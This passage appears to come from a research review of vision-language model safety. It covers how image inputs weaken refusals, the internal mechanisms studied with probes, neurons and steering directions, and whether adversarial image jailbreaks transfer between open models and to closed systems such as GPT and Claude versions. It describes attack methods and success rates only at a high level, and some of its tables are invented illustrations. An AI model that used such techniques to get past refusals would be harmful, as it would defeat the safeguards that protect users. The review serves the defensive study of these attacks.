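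One side effect of the training suggests that such a test could find something. The first round used answers with no reasoning before them, and the connectors learned to suppress the language models' reasoning even though the models' weights never changed. With reasoning switched on, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoned in only 19% of its responses to MMMU-Pro, and the 32-billion-parameter model in 62%. A later round of reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct and reasoned answers, largely restored the reasoning. If a connector can suppress reasoning in a frozen model, it might also suppress refusals whenever there is an image. Relying on a connector to add refusals would also be unwise. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues warn that behaviour taught this way works like an instruction in the prompt, which a stronger prompt can override.

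### An experiment to isolate the fusion mechanism

No study has shown whether projected tokens, a resampler or cross-attention preserves refusals best. To find out, researchers could train six models from the same backbone, encoder and data, using each of the three fusion mechanisms once with the language model frozen and once with it updated. An early-fusion model can't be included in this design because it has no earlier text model to start from.

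The researchers would test the backbone on a set of harmful and harmless requests, then test each of the six models on the same requests with and without images. Without images, the three frozen models should match the backbone exactly. With images, differences among the frozen models would show the effect of the fusion mechanism alone. Differences among the updated models would show whether some mechanisms also lead to more damage during training.

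Suppose the attack success rates with images for four of the models were as follows.

| Invented example | Language model frozen | Language model updated | Effect of updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected tokens | 20% | 45% | +25 points |
| Cross-attention | 15% | 25% | +10 points |

Updating the language model does more harm with projected tokens than with cross-attention, and the difference between the two effects, 15 points, is called the interaction. A researcher who had only the equivalents of LLaVA-1.5 (projected tokens, updated) and Llama 3.2 Vision (cross-attention, frozen) would find a gap of 30 points. Crediting cross-attention with the whole gap would be a mistake, because changing the mechanism alone would lower the rate by 5 points if the language model were frozen and 20 if it were updated.

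Some differences between the models can't be removed. A resampler may pass on 64 vectors where LLaVA-1.5's connector passes on 576, and cross-attention adds layers to the network. Researchers can't equalise the vector count, parameter count and amount of computation all at once, so they would have to choose one to match and report the others. They would also have to confirm that each model can read the test images, because a model that misses a dangerous object may look safe or unsafe for the wrong reason.

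Training the matched models would require a modest amount of compute. Lee, Kim and colleagues adapted one model in about six hours on four H100 graphics processors. Training each of the six models three times, to measure chance variation, would take about four and a half days on the same equipment if every run took that long.

Existing studies fill only the first row of the design, and they use different backbones.

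| Fusion mechanism | Language model updated | Language model frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Projected tokens | Lee, Kim and colleagues measured safety; Karamcheti and colleagues measured performance and briefly probed safety | Lee, O'Neill and colleagues measured performance only |
| Resampler | no matched study; the first Qwen-VL is a released example | no matched study |
| Cross-attention | no matched study | no matched study; Llama 3.2 Vision is a released example |

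Karamcheti and colleagues list resamplers among the designs they didn't examine. The easiest missing model to add is a version of Llama 2 Chat with projected tokens and a frozen language model, since Lee, Kim and colleagues have already trained and tested the version in which the language model is updated. With the language model frozen, the success rate of text attacks would stay at 10.4%. If the frozen version still failed on most of the image benchmarks, forgetting during training could not be the main reason for the 96.2% rate.

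## Measuring what happens inside the models

A vision-language model built like LLaVA has the same number of layers as the language model it is built on, and each layer produces vectors of the same length. Researchers can therefore give both models the same text and compare their hidden states layer by layer, as Lee, Kim and colleagues did with Llama 2. Researchers can also give the vision-language model a photograph and then a written description of it, and find the layers where the hidden states differ. These comparisons can help explain why a model refuses the description but accepts the picture, which refusal rates alone can't do.

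### Matched captions and images

In *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024) collected 20,531 images from two public datasets. Of these, 10,631 show alcohol, cigarettes, guns, knives or insulting gestures, and 9,900 show blood or pornography. They used LLaVA-NeXT to caption each image, so that every image was paired with a text of roughly the same meaning.

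The researchers asked three vision-language models to describe the harmful content of each caption and each image. They also gave the captions to the text models. Llama 2 7B judged whether each response was toxic. The table shows the percentage of items on which each model avoided a toxic response, averaged equally over the seven types of content.

| Vision-language model | Text model | Text model, captions | Vision-language model, captions | Vision-language model, images |
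|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | Mistral 7B | 33.8 | 33.0 | 0.9 |
| InstructBLIP | Vicuna 7B | 23.5 | 22.8 | 0.4 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | Qwen-Chat 7B | 75.9 | 74.6 | 4.6 |

Adaptation hardly changed the response to captions, so the weight effect was at most 1.3 points. This is much smaller than the 44-point effect Lee, Kim and colleagues measured on Llama 2, but most of that effect came from requests disguised by jailbreak prompts, whereas these captions were undisguised. The gap between captions and images is large in all three models.

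The test covers only part of what "safety" usually means. Describing a photograph of a cigarette does not help anyone do something dangerous, and many users would want the description. Two of the text models also gave toxic responses to most captions, so there was little safe behaviour to carry over from them.

### Where the refusal begins

To find the layers involved, Xu and colleagues took each layer's hidden state at the last position of the input and applied the model's final output step to it. This gives the probability of each possible next word as if the model had stopped at that layer. For layer *j* and word *x*, they calculated

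D*ⱼ*(*x*) = log(P*ⱼ*(*x*) / P*ⱼ₋₁*(*x*))

For example, if the probability of "sorry" rises from 0.01 after layer 14 to 0.08 after layer 15, D is log 8, or about 2.1. They took the start of a refusal to be the first layer where the probability of "sorry" or a similar word rose more than that of any other word in the vocabulary.

On captions that the models declined, this happened within a limited band of layers, where attention from the last position to the harmful words was also strongest. When the researchers blocked information from those words in five layers at a time, the models became less cautious, especially when the blocked layers covered that band. However, the researchers had also instructed the models to reply "Sorry but I cannot" to toxic input, so the band may partly be where a model carries out that instruction.

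Xu and colleagues then compared the average hidden states of each image and its caption. In the layers where refusals begin, the similarity was well below CLIP's score for the same pairs. They concluded that the layers responsible for refusal don't receive the meaning of an image in a form they can use. The comparison with CLIP is weak evidence for this, because similarity scores from two different networks have no common scale.

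In a more direct test, they added the caption's average hidden state to the hidden states of the image, and the models declined harmful images much more often, especially when the addition was in the same band. This shows that the refusal layers still work when there is an image. It doesn't prove that poor alignment caused the failures, since the addition also gave the models information from a written description of the harm.

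### Training images to resemble their captions

The proposed remedy, text-guided alignment, changes vision-language adaptation so that an image produces hidden states similar to those of its caption. It uses LLaVA's training images and adds no refusal examples with pictures. For each image, LLaVA-1.5 writes a caption, and a search model retrieves a related text from a collection of about 1.16 million. With I, C and R for the average hidden states of the image, the caption and the retrieved text, training lowers this quantity at every layer, alongside the usual error in predicting the answer:

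−cos(I, C) + log(1 + exp(cos(R, C) − cos(I, C)))

Here cos measures how similar two directions are. If the retrieved text has a similarity of 0.5 to the caption, raising the image's similarity to the caption from 0.6 to 0.8 lowers the quantity from 0.04 to −0.25. The second term also pushes the image to be closer to the caption than the retrieved text is.

Xu and colleagues trained a model this way on Mistral 7B. It avoided toxic responses to 21.2% of the harmful images on average, compared with 0.9% for LLaVA-1.6 on the same backbone, and its scores on ordinary image tasks stayed about the same. The improvement was partial, since Mistral itself avoided toxic responses to 33.8% of captions.

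The retrieved texts could have inflated the result, because the collection included 5,000 harmful texts that might have warned the model in words. In two further tests, retrieved texts didn't make LLaVA-1.5 much safer, and even without them the new model was safer than LLaVA-1.5, which makes this less likely to be the whole explanation.

This may depend on LLaVA's design. In Chameleon, where images and text share one token space, Rando and colleagues found that a protection trained only on text also worked on images.

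### Missing the danger or failing to act on it

Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, also concluded that models fail to recognise harm in images. They studied LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B, and made a text version of each request by replacing its image with a caption. At each layer they trained a probe, a simple classifier that labels requests as safe or unsafe using only the hidden state. In the middle layers the probes were about 90% accurate on text and about 65% on requests with images.

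Given requests with images, probes trained on text labelled about 95% of the safe requests as safe, but also about 70% of the unsafe ones. Adding an image had shifted the hidden states towards those of safe text. The similarity between this shift and the direction from unsafe to safe text was above 0.7 for requests the model complied with and below 0.2 for those it refused.

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, dispute this account, arguing that the models recognise the harm but still fail to refuse. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, ShareGPT4V-7B and InternVL-Chat-19B, the internal representations of harmless requests, refused harmful requests and answered harmful requests formed three distinct groups. Probes separated these groups almost perfectly in the middle and deep layers of LLaVA-1.5. Many of the harmful answers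 also included a warning about risk or illegality.

The disagreement comes largely from the test data. The earlier work moved the harmful part of the request from the text into the image, so the wording changed along with the picture. Wei and colleagues point out that some harms, such as fraud, are also hard to recognise from a picture alone. They instead left the harmful request in the text and added an image. A model could easily miss a danger that appears only in a picture and also fail to act on one it has read, so each explanation may be right for different inputs.

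A probe can separate explicitly harmful requests from harmless ones without showing that the model recognises harm, because the harmful requests contain words that the harmless ones don't. The probe may be detecting this difference in vocabulary even if the model doesn't use it to decide anything.

### Safety neurons for text and for images

Li and colleagues looked for individual neurons that affect refusals in the ten models whose refusal rates appear earlier. A neuron here is a single number in the output of one part of a layer. They first picked neurons whose activity differed between refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones. They then altered these one at a time and kept those that affected the probability of a refusal more than randomly chosen neurons did.

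For text, between 48 and 130 neurons per model remained, about 0.01% of the total. For images, the researchers paired 2,417 harmful pictures with one neutral question and found between zero and nine neurons per model. The pattern was the same in models adapted from a text model and in those released as multimodal from the start.

Altering all the text neurons together also lowered every model's refusals on a separate set of harmful questions, by 2 to 21 percentage points. Altering the image neurons had large effects with pictures like those used to find them, but on new material it changed refusals by at most 6.3 points and sometimes raised them. These neurons seem to respond to features of one image collection, since 82.5% of the harmful pictures came from a single dataset.

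Gemma 4 refused more than 90% of the harmful pictures, so finding no image neurons in it suggests that its refusals depend on activity spread over many neurons. No image neurons were found in GLM-4.1V either, but it refused only 5.7% of the pictures, so there were almost no refusals to explain.

Li and colleagues also measured directions, which are patterns of activity across many neurons. They concluded that about five directions cover text safety, while image safety needs at least 50. Their results for Qwen2.5-VL only weakly support the figure of 50. Removing one image-related direction lowered refusals by 30 points, compared with 5 for one random direction. Removing 50 lowered them by 53 points, compared with 25 for 50 random directions. After subtracting the random effect, one direction accounts for 25 points and 50 directions for only 28.

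### The effect of an empty image

If images weaken refusal only because a model misreads what they show, a blank image should do nothing. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, tested this on 17 open models, five of them with reasoning both on and off, which gave 22 settings. They used 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sound risky. With H and F for the shares of harmful and harmless requests refused, they defined a model's refusal threshold as

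*c* = −½(*z*(H) + *z*(F))

where *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A lower *c* means that the model refuses more readily. Qwen3-VL-2B refused 90.1% of the harmful requests and 40.0% of the harmless ones as text, which gives −0.52. With a blank image the shares rose to 96.8% and 74.1%, and *c* fell to −1.25.

The blank image clearly moved the threshold in 17 of the 22 settings, making it stricter in ten and looser in seven. Ordinary photographs had nearly the same effect as the blank image. Neutral text of the same length mostly did not, so the added length can't explain most of the shifts.

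Zhang and colleagues say this refutes Li and colleagues' conclusion that refusal depends mainly on the text. The two results conflict less than that suggests, because Li and colleagues kept only harmful requests that at least eight of their ten models refused as text, which left little room for an image to increase refusals. On Qwen3-VL-8B, a blank image raised refusals of harmful requests only from 96.9% to 98.5%, but those of harmless requests from 50.3% to 77.6%. The text can decide clear cases while the image changes the outcome in borderline ones. But in three models, including one version of LLaVA-1.5, a blank image reduced refusals of harmful requests by 24 to 33 percentage points, so the text doesn't always decide clear cases.

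The order of the input helps to locate the effect. In 19 settings the image came after the request. Because these models process their input from left to right, the hidden states for the words of the request were the same with and without the image, yet refusal changed clearly in 14 of the 19. In those 14 settings the image must have acted on a later step, closer to the decision to answer or refuse.

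### Predicting a refusal and causing one

A signal that predicts refusals in text may play no part in an image's effect on the model. In five models, Zhang and colleagues measured a "refusal signal", a direction in the hidden state that separates requests the model refuses from those it answers. They used the signal's relationship to refusals on text to predict the effect of a blank image on harmless requests. The developers of VLGuard released two versions of LLaVA-1.5, called Clean and Mixed.

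| Model | Actual change in refusals (points) | Change predicted from the signal (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +27.6 | +15.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 Clean | −16.6 | −13.3 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | −23.7 | −50.8 |
| Kimi-VL | +19.0 | −2.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 Mixed | +15.2 | −0.2 |

Kimi-VL shows most clearly that a signal can track refusals on text without explaining why an image increases them. On text, a refused request had a stronger signal than an answered one in 94% of random pairs, but the image raised refusals by 19 percentage points while the signal hardly changed. The two LLaVA versions also differ from each other despite sharing a design, so a mechanism can vary even within one model family.

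Interventions give better evidence of a cause. In Qwen3-VL-8B, researchers measured the average change that a blank image makes to the hidden state at the last position of the input, then added that change to 100 harmless requests with no image. Refusals rose from 44 to 65, while adding a random change of the same size gave 39. Subtracting the change from requests that did have the image lowered refusals from 81 to 64. The change at that one position therefore accounts for about half of the image's effect on refusals in the one model tested.

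*A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (Yin, Bodin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on harmful requests in five models, at three layers each. Subtracting the average image shift restored more refusals than subtracting a random direction in 13 of the 15 cases. At the middle layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, subtracting the image shift raised the refusal rate from 15.9% to 61.9%, while subtracting the random direction left it at 15.9%.

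The measured effect depends heavily on how a study counts refusals, because much of what changes is the wording of refusals rather than the decision to refuse. Yin and colleagues looked for standard refusal phrases at the start of each response and found an average gain of 41 points over the 15 cases. When a judge model read the responses instead, the gain was 8 points, because the judge counted many of the original responses as refusals already. Li and colleagues found a similar difference in Qwen3.5-9B, where altering the text neurons reduced refusals by 30.5 points when they counted phrases and by 7.5 when a judge read the responses.

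### Other families and closed systems

Across the model families, adding an image moves the hidden states in a consistent direction. Yin and colleagues found that the directions for harmless images and for images from attack benchmarks had a similarity of at least 0.75 in all 15 cases. The movement makes models stricter in some families and looser in others.

A correction calculated for one model may also be useless in another. LLaVA-1.5-13B and Pixtral-12B both use vectors of 5,120 numbers, so Yin and colleagues could try each model's correction on the other. Neither restored refusals, and the two directions were almost unrelated, with similarities below 0.04. This doesn't show that the mechanisms differ, because separately trained networks needn't store the same information in the same positions. A model and its own backbone start from the same weights, which makes their hidden states easier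 to compare.

Only the developers of closed systems can run these tests on them. At Anthropic, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) analysed Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained a second network to break the model's middle-layer activity into as many as 34 million features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They used only text for this training, but the features also responded to images of the same concepts, so Claude 3 Sonnet represented some ideas in a form common to text and pictures. The analysis concerned concepts rather than refusals, so it does not show whether a picture of something dangerous would trigger the same caution in Claude as a description of it.

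## Whether attack results carry over between open models

If a whole class of models shares a weakness, an image that exposes it in one model should affect others too. To test this, researchers develop an image on one model, the surrogate, until that model answers harmful requests that accompany the image. They then give the same image and requests to other models. Transfer is the degree to which the image has the same effect on them.

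Earlier research gave good reasons to expect attacks to transfer between models. Images that fool one image classifier often fool others, and some text attacks developed on open language models also work on closed ones.

### A test on more than 40 models

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, looked for transfer among more than 40 open models, most of them from the Prismatic family. They trained 18 of the models themselves, combining six backbones (Llama 2 Chat, Llama 3, Mistral, Phi-3 and two sizes of Gemma) with three choices of vision encoder.

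Claude 3 Opus rated each response from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful and useful to someone with a harmful aim), and the researchers rescaled the ratings to run from 0% to 100%. Their percentages are therefore average ratings, not attack success rates. A score of 15% corresponds to an average rating of 1.6, and 87.5% to 4.5. They also scored each model with the unaltered starting image, to discount requests the model would have answered anyway.

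Researchers developed an attack image on each of 30 models, and every model failed when given its own image. Models whose backbones had gone through safety training failed about as quickly as the rest. But the images had little or no effect on any other model, even one with the same encoder or backbone. The researchers then developed three more images, each on a group of eight models at once. Each image worked on all eight models in its group but on none outside it.

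Transfer appeared only when the researchers turned to models that were almost copies of each other.

| Surrogate | Model tested | Result on the tested model |
|---|---|---|
| One model | A different model, even with a shared encoder or backbone | little or no change |
| Eight varied models | A model outside the group | little or no change |
| A model trained on LLaVA-1.5's data | The same model with added training data | score rose from about 15% to 40–60% |
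| A model after one pass through its data | The same model after three passes | about 40%, compared with about 30% without the developed image |
| A one-stage model | Its two-stage version | no transfer |
| Eight near-identical models | A ninth | close to the maximum, unless the ninth was the two-stage model |

The models in the third row had the same encoder, the same backbone and the same random starting values for the connector. The surrogate scored 87.5%, so between a third and three-fifths of the image's effect carried over. Further training on the same data also weakened the effect, and by the third pass only about a sixth of it was left.

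The failure of attacks to transfer between the one-stage and two-stage versions is the most informative result, because the only difference in training is that the two-stage version begins its main training with an already trained connector. Schaeffer and colleagues think this suggests that how image information enters the language model is a critical factor in transfer. The evidence comes from a single two-stage model, but even an attack image developed on all eight closely related models failed to affect it.

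Schaeffer and colleagues report that they mostly failed to find transferable images despite serious efforts, but they don't claim that such images are impossible. They say that a different way of developing the images might have changed the results. They also have no precise definition of "highly similar" models, so other researchers can't use their results to determine in advance whether two models are similar enough for an attack to transfer.

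### The same question for Chameleon

Chameleon has no separate connector because its images and text share one token space. If the connector were the only obstacle to transfer, attack images might carry over more easily between Chameleon models.

Rando and colleagues developed attack images on the 7-billion-parameter Chameleon, then tested them with 80 harmful requests on the 30-billion-parameter version and on a LLaVA-1.6 model built on Llama 3. The attack success rate stayed at 0.0% on the larger Chameleon and rose from 8.8% to 10.0% on LLaVA-1.6, a difference of one request.

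The paper's headline success rates on the original model, the smaller Chameleon, exceed 70%, but they exaggerate this contrast because the researchers measured them with a modified image-processing step. When the model processed images normally, one type of image stopped working, and the success rate for the other fell from 71.3% to 47.5%. The fairest comparison is therefore between 47.5% on the original model and 0.0% and 10.0% on the other two. The larger Chameleon was also a hard target, since it refused 98.8% of the requests with no attack.

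Text inputs developed on the smaller Chameleon transferred better, but inconsistently. One version raised LLaVA-1.6's attack success rate to 41.3%, while another lowered it slightly, to 7.5%. On the larger Chameleon, the best text input reached only 6.3%.

Protection did carry over from text to images. Rando and colleagues applied a defence trained only on text to the smaller Chameleon, then developed new attack images on the protected model. With a separate image for each request, the attack success rate fell from about 70% to between 0.0% and 3.8%. With one image for all requests, it was at most 10.0%.

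Part of this improvement seems to come from broken output. The protected model refused only about 65% of the requests that came with their own images, so roughly a third of its responses were neither refusals nor harmful. The researchers say the defence often makes models produce gibberish, and they did not count responses full of special characters as successes. The model gave less harmful information, but it may not have been very useful for other tasks.

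### A general weakness and a transferable input

These results show both whether each model has some image that makes it answer harmful requests and whether an image that works on one model works on another. Schaeffer and colleagues attacked 30 models individually, and each attack produced an image that worked on the model it was made with. When each image was tried on the other 29 models, it had little or no effect in any of the 870 pairings.

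Every model they attacked therefore had the weakness, but the particular input did not carry over between models. A researcher who finds such an image for LLaVA-1.5 has good grounds to expect that one exists for a similar open model, but little reason to expect the LLaVA image to work on it.

The evidence that attacks generally transfer poorly also comes from a narrow range of models. The attacked models that Schaeffer and colleagues list in the 2025 conference version have at most 13 billion parameters. Nearly all of them come from the Prismatic code and use projected tokens. Qwen-VL-Chat, which has a resampler, is an exception, and none use cross-attention. Rando and colleagues add one early-fusion model, the smaller Chameleon, which is the only one they used to develop images.

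Attacks on a model's confidence, which is unrelated to refusal, also carried over poorly to other models. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) measures the chance that a model gives a correct answer a higher confidence score than an incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Images altered to disrupt one model's confidence lowered this figure by 0.444 to 0.760 on that model. In 18 tests on other models, most drops were below 0.03, and the largest was 0.051, when images made to disrupt LLaVA were tested on Molmo.

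An explanation of why an attack works may generalise even less well than the weakness it exploits. In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026) gave the same sets of images and 313 harmful requests to five models, three of them open-weight. Unlike the images in the studies above, these had not been fitted to any model's weights. On most of the models, the requests rarely succeeded alone or with a harmless picture, but succeeded much more often with the attack images. Some images can therefore affect several models, presumably because the models interpret their content in similar ways.

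The researchers tested whether the attacks depended on each image being related to its request. On Qwen3-VL-8B, pairing requests with images meant for other requests lowered the attack success rate by about 12 percentage points. On the other four models, they either found no detectable effect or couldn't interpret the result clearly. The drop on Qwen3-VL-8B is only slightly larger than the disagreement between judges, which was about 10 points. A study of Qwen3-VL-8B alone could easily have presented the image's relevance to the request as a general explanation for the attacks' success.

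### Why similarity matters

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difference in how text and image attacks transfer to the way models store information. Two models can give the same answers while representing their inputs differently. A change to the input should therefore affect both models alike, but a change to one model's internal representation may have no effect on the other.

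Their simplest case is a network with the output

*f*(*x*) = *w* · φ(*x*)

where φ(*x*) is the list of numbers that represents the input *x*, and *w* is a list of weights. A second network represents the same input as *Q*⁻¹φ(*x*) and uses the weights *Q*ᵀ*w*, where *Q* is an invertible matrix. The *Q*s cancel, so both networks give identical outputs. But if someone adds δ to the representation, the first network's output changes by *w* · δ and the second's by *w* · *Q*δ.

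Suppose the first network takes its output from the first of two numbers, and the second network stores the same information in the second number and takes its output from there. Adding 2 to the first number raises the first network's output by 2 and leaves the second network's output unchanged.

A chance match becomes very unlikely as the number of dimensions grows. If *Q* is a random rotation in *H* dimensions, the change that does the most harm to the first network has an effect on the second that is, on average, about √(2/(π*H*)) times as large. For LLaVA-1.5's larger backbone, which has 5,120 dimensions, the effect is about 1% as large, and half the time it goes in the opposite direction. Real models differ by more than a rotation, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, so the formula illustrates the argument but doesn't predict transfer rates.

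Although an image is an input, Gupta and colleagues propose that it acts like a change to the representation, because each model's connector converts images into vectors in its own way. They compared the vectors that different Prismatic models produced for 100 ordinary images. No two models had similar vectors just after the connector, but models with the same backbone had similar vectors by the last layer. When the researchers changed the vectors after the connector instead of the image, the changes could transfer. Their explanation fits well with the failure of attacks to transfer between the one-stage and two-stage models, which differ in how the connector was trained.

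Text attacks could transfer between models in the same family where image attacks had failed to, but they were far from reliable. The researchers developed text inputs on two Prismatic models at a time and tested them on 14 others, with no image. Success rates on individual models ranged from 0% to 100% and tended to be higher when the backbone was the same.

Under this account, attacks could transfer between models with similar representations. Gupta and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning one 3-billion-parameter Llama model on three datasets to make 13 versions. The versions' internal representations had a similarity above 0.9, and changes developed on one version often worked fully on others. Similarity between independently developed language models was below 0.05, and changes developed on one mostly had no effect on another.

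Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, found a related pattern with ordinary text inputs. They gave 10,329 adversarial prompts to 20 open language models and compared all 380 pairings. To measure similarity, they found the 100 nearest neighbours of each of 10,000 harmless prompts inside each model, then checked how much two models' lists overlapped. A prompt's strength on one model was always a good guide to its success on the other when the two models were highly similar, but only sometimes when they were dissimilar.

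This correlation could come from something else that related models share, such as safety training. Angell and colleagues therefore made three pairs of models more similar by training them further on harmless material, and transfer increased in all three pairs. This is fairly good evidence that similarity is a cause, but it comes only from text, and nobody has yet shown that any similarity score predicts the transfer of image attacks between two given vision-language models.

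Differences between vision encoders may also contribute to transfer failures. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports that different encoders give weight to different regions of the same image. These differences can't explain why attacks failed to transfer between models with the same encoder.

### Reports of successful transfer

Some papers do report transfer between open models. Niu and colleagues claimed in 2024 that images developed on versions of MiniGPT-4 also worked on LLaVA and several other models. Schaeffer and colleagues give several reasons to doubt this:

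- Niu and colleagues counted a response as a success if it didn't begin with a standard refusal phrase, so nonsense counted too.
- They didn't report how often the models refused without the developed images. LLaVA's success rate of about 25% was close to what Schaeffer and colleagues measured with ordinary images.
- Many of the differences between conditions were about 5 percentage points, while random variation between responses moved the results of Schaeffer and colleagues by about 10.

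Schaeffer and colleagues also gave LLaVA a request that Niu and colleagues had used to illustrate transfer, but without any image. The response was almost the same.

Measuring transfer as a change from a baseline avoids much of this problem. If a model answers 25 of 100 harmful requests with an ordinary photograph and 27 with an attack image, the attack success rate is 27%, but the image accounts for only 2 percentage points. Angell and colleagues found that weaker judges also greatly overestimate transfer, because they label harmless responses as successful attacks if the model hasn't refused.

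Two other papers are harder to dismiss. *Multi-Faceted Attack* (2025) reports that images developed on one vision encoder also affect a wide range of models not used to develop them. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, conclude that altered images affect models mainly through the vision encoder. If so, models with the same encoder should be vulnerable to the same images, which is not what Schaeffer and colleagues found.

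The results may conflict partly because the studies measured different kinds of failure. Malik and colleagues worked mostly on wrong captions and wrong answers to questions about images. An encoder that misrepresents a picture could cause such errors in any model that uses it. An image meant to elicit a detailed harmful answer has to push the language model towards a particular kind of response, and whether it succeeds probably depends more on the connector and the backbone than on the encoder. A study could test this by measuring both kinds of failure with the same images on the same models.

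### Testing a defence on one checkpoint

Attack images often stop working when a model changes, so a defence can look effective when the model is still vulnerable. In the experiment on checkpoints, two further passes of ordinary training cut the image's score from 87.5% to about 40%. Schaeffer and colleagues also attacked the later checkpoint directly, and it failed, as did every other model they attacked this way. Someone who tested it only with the old image could wrongly conclude that the extra training had made it much safer.

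A defended model therefore needs to be tested with images developed on that model with the defence in place. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, for example, evaluates defences including randomised smoothing, which combines a model's results over many noisy copies of an image. Smoothing seemed to work against transferred images but failed against images designed to defeat it.

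The same doubt applies to one of the defences that Malik and colleagues recommend, which is to alter each image at random before the model processes it. This raised the performance of ordinary models on attacked images from near zero to about the level of specially hardened ones. But the attacker in that test, who had the model's weights, didn't know about the random alterations. An attacker who knew about them might do better.

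Even a well-tested defence may not work on every model. Malik and colleagues also trained models with hardened vision encoders, which produced much less toxic text under attack, but only within the LLaVA framework. Whether the same encoders would protect a model with cross-attention is an open question. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) tests its defence on both LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, an open model patterned on Flamingo. It attacks each defended model with images developed on the same type of model and images developed on the other type, and reports better resistance to both. The images from the other type are the easier test if they do little damage to an undefended model.

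Because open models are generally vulnerable to these attacks, a promising defence is worth trying on several of them. Attack images do not transfer between models, so each model needs its own attack images. A convincing test would use models with different encoders, connectors and backbones, along with a control model that had the same amount of additional training but no defence. The control would show how much protection comes merely from changing the weights.

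Fine-tuned copies of a public checkpoint meet the condition under which attack images do transfer. *Simulated Ensemble Attack* (2025) reports success rates above 86% on fine-tuned versions of public vision-language models, including versions with extra safety training. A company that adapts an open model for its product therefore can't assume that its changes will stop attack images developed on the original.

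## Whether attack results carry over to closed systems

Because outside researchers don't have a closed system's weights, they develop attack images on open models and test whether those images also work on the closed system. Papers report an "attack success rate" for two different outcomes. In a misdescription test, the researcher asks a harmless question, such as what the picture shows, and counts a success if the system describes something else. In a refusal test, the researcher sends a harmful request with the picture and counts a success if the system answers it.

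Misdescription carries over well to the closed systems of 2026. The evidence on refusals comes mostly from older systems and is mixed.

### Misdescribed images

In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) paired 1,000 photographs with 1,000 unrelated target images. They altered each photograph so slightly that it still looked much the same to a person, to try to make a system describe the target instead. They used five open image encoders, including three versions of CLIP, as surrogates.

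Each system described the altered photograph and the target in at most 25 words. GPT-4o then scored the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as a success. The table shows average success rates for the team's new method, IAU-FOA, and four earlier ones.

| Method | Six open models | Six closed systems | Five newer closed systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 1.2% | 0.6% | – |
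| M-Attack | 59.2% | 34.8% | – |
| M-Attack-v2 | 74.7% | 53.7% | 41.7% |
| MPCAttack | 78.5% | 58.9% | 45.2% |
| IAU-FOA | 86.3% | 75.0% | 66.7% |

The researchers tested the five newer systems in August 2026: three GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. With the new method, the rates ranged from 55.7% on GPT-5.6 Luna to 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash.

Results on open models were a good guide to which attack method works best on closed systems, but not to how often it succeeds. The eight methods that Jia and colleagues tested ranked in the same order by average success rate on the open models and on the six closed systems. But M-Attack-v2's average success rate was 21 percentage points higher on the open models than on the six closed systems, and 33 points higher than on the newer closed systems.

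The weakest methods provide a baseline. AnyAttack's images went through the same scoring and almost never counted as a success, so GPT-4o rarely rates two unrelated pictures as similar. Nearly all of the 66.7% must therefore come from the alterations. The baseline can be higher, however. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on 15 models, including the open model Gemma 3. Four weak methods scored between 9% and 16% on Gemma 3 and at most 2% on every other model. Some of the 30.2% that M-Attack-v2 scored on Gemma 3 may therefore not come from the attack.

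The 75.0% for the six older closed systems may be slightly inflated, because Jia and colleagues chose their method's settings using tests on those same systems. The reported tests for choosing settings didn't include the five newer systems, so the 66.7% for those systems is a better estimate for a system the attacker has never tried. Small samples can also mislead. On the six older systems, the same method scored 85.5% with 100 image pairs, over 10 points more than with 1,000.

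### How the similarity threshold changes the result

The score at which a description counts as a success strongly affects the success rate. Suppose the original photograph shows a dog on a beach, the target image shows a red bus outside a stone church, and four systems describe the altered photograph.

| Invented description | Score | Success at 0.5 | Success at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A red bus parked outside an old church | 0.9 | yes | yes |
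| A bus on a city street | 0.6 | yes | no |
| Cars waiting at a traffic light | 0.4 | no | no |
| A dog running along a beach | 0.0 | no | no |

The same descriptions give a success rate of 50% at a threshold of 0.5 and 25% at 0.8. The invented scores follow the judge model's instructions in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026). A score between 0.5 and 0.7 means the same subject with details missing or a different perspective, and a score between 0.8 and 0.9 means the same subject with a closely related description. The success rate at 0.5 therefore measures how often the system names the wrong subject, and the rate at 0.8 measures how often it describes the target image fairly closely.

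Wang and colleagues reported their results at several thresholds, again for 1,000 image pairs. These are the success rates for M-Attack-v2.

| Model or system | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-13B (open) | 81.7% | 62.2% | 58.8% | 42.5% |
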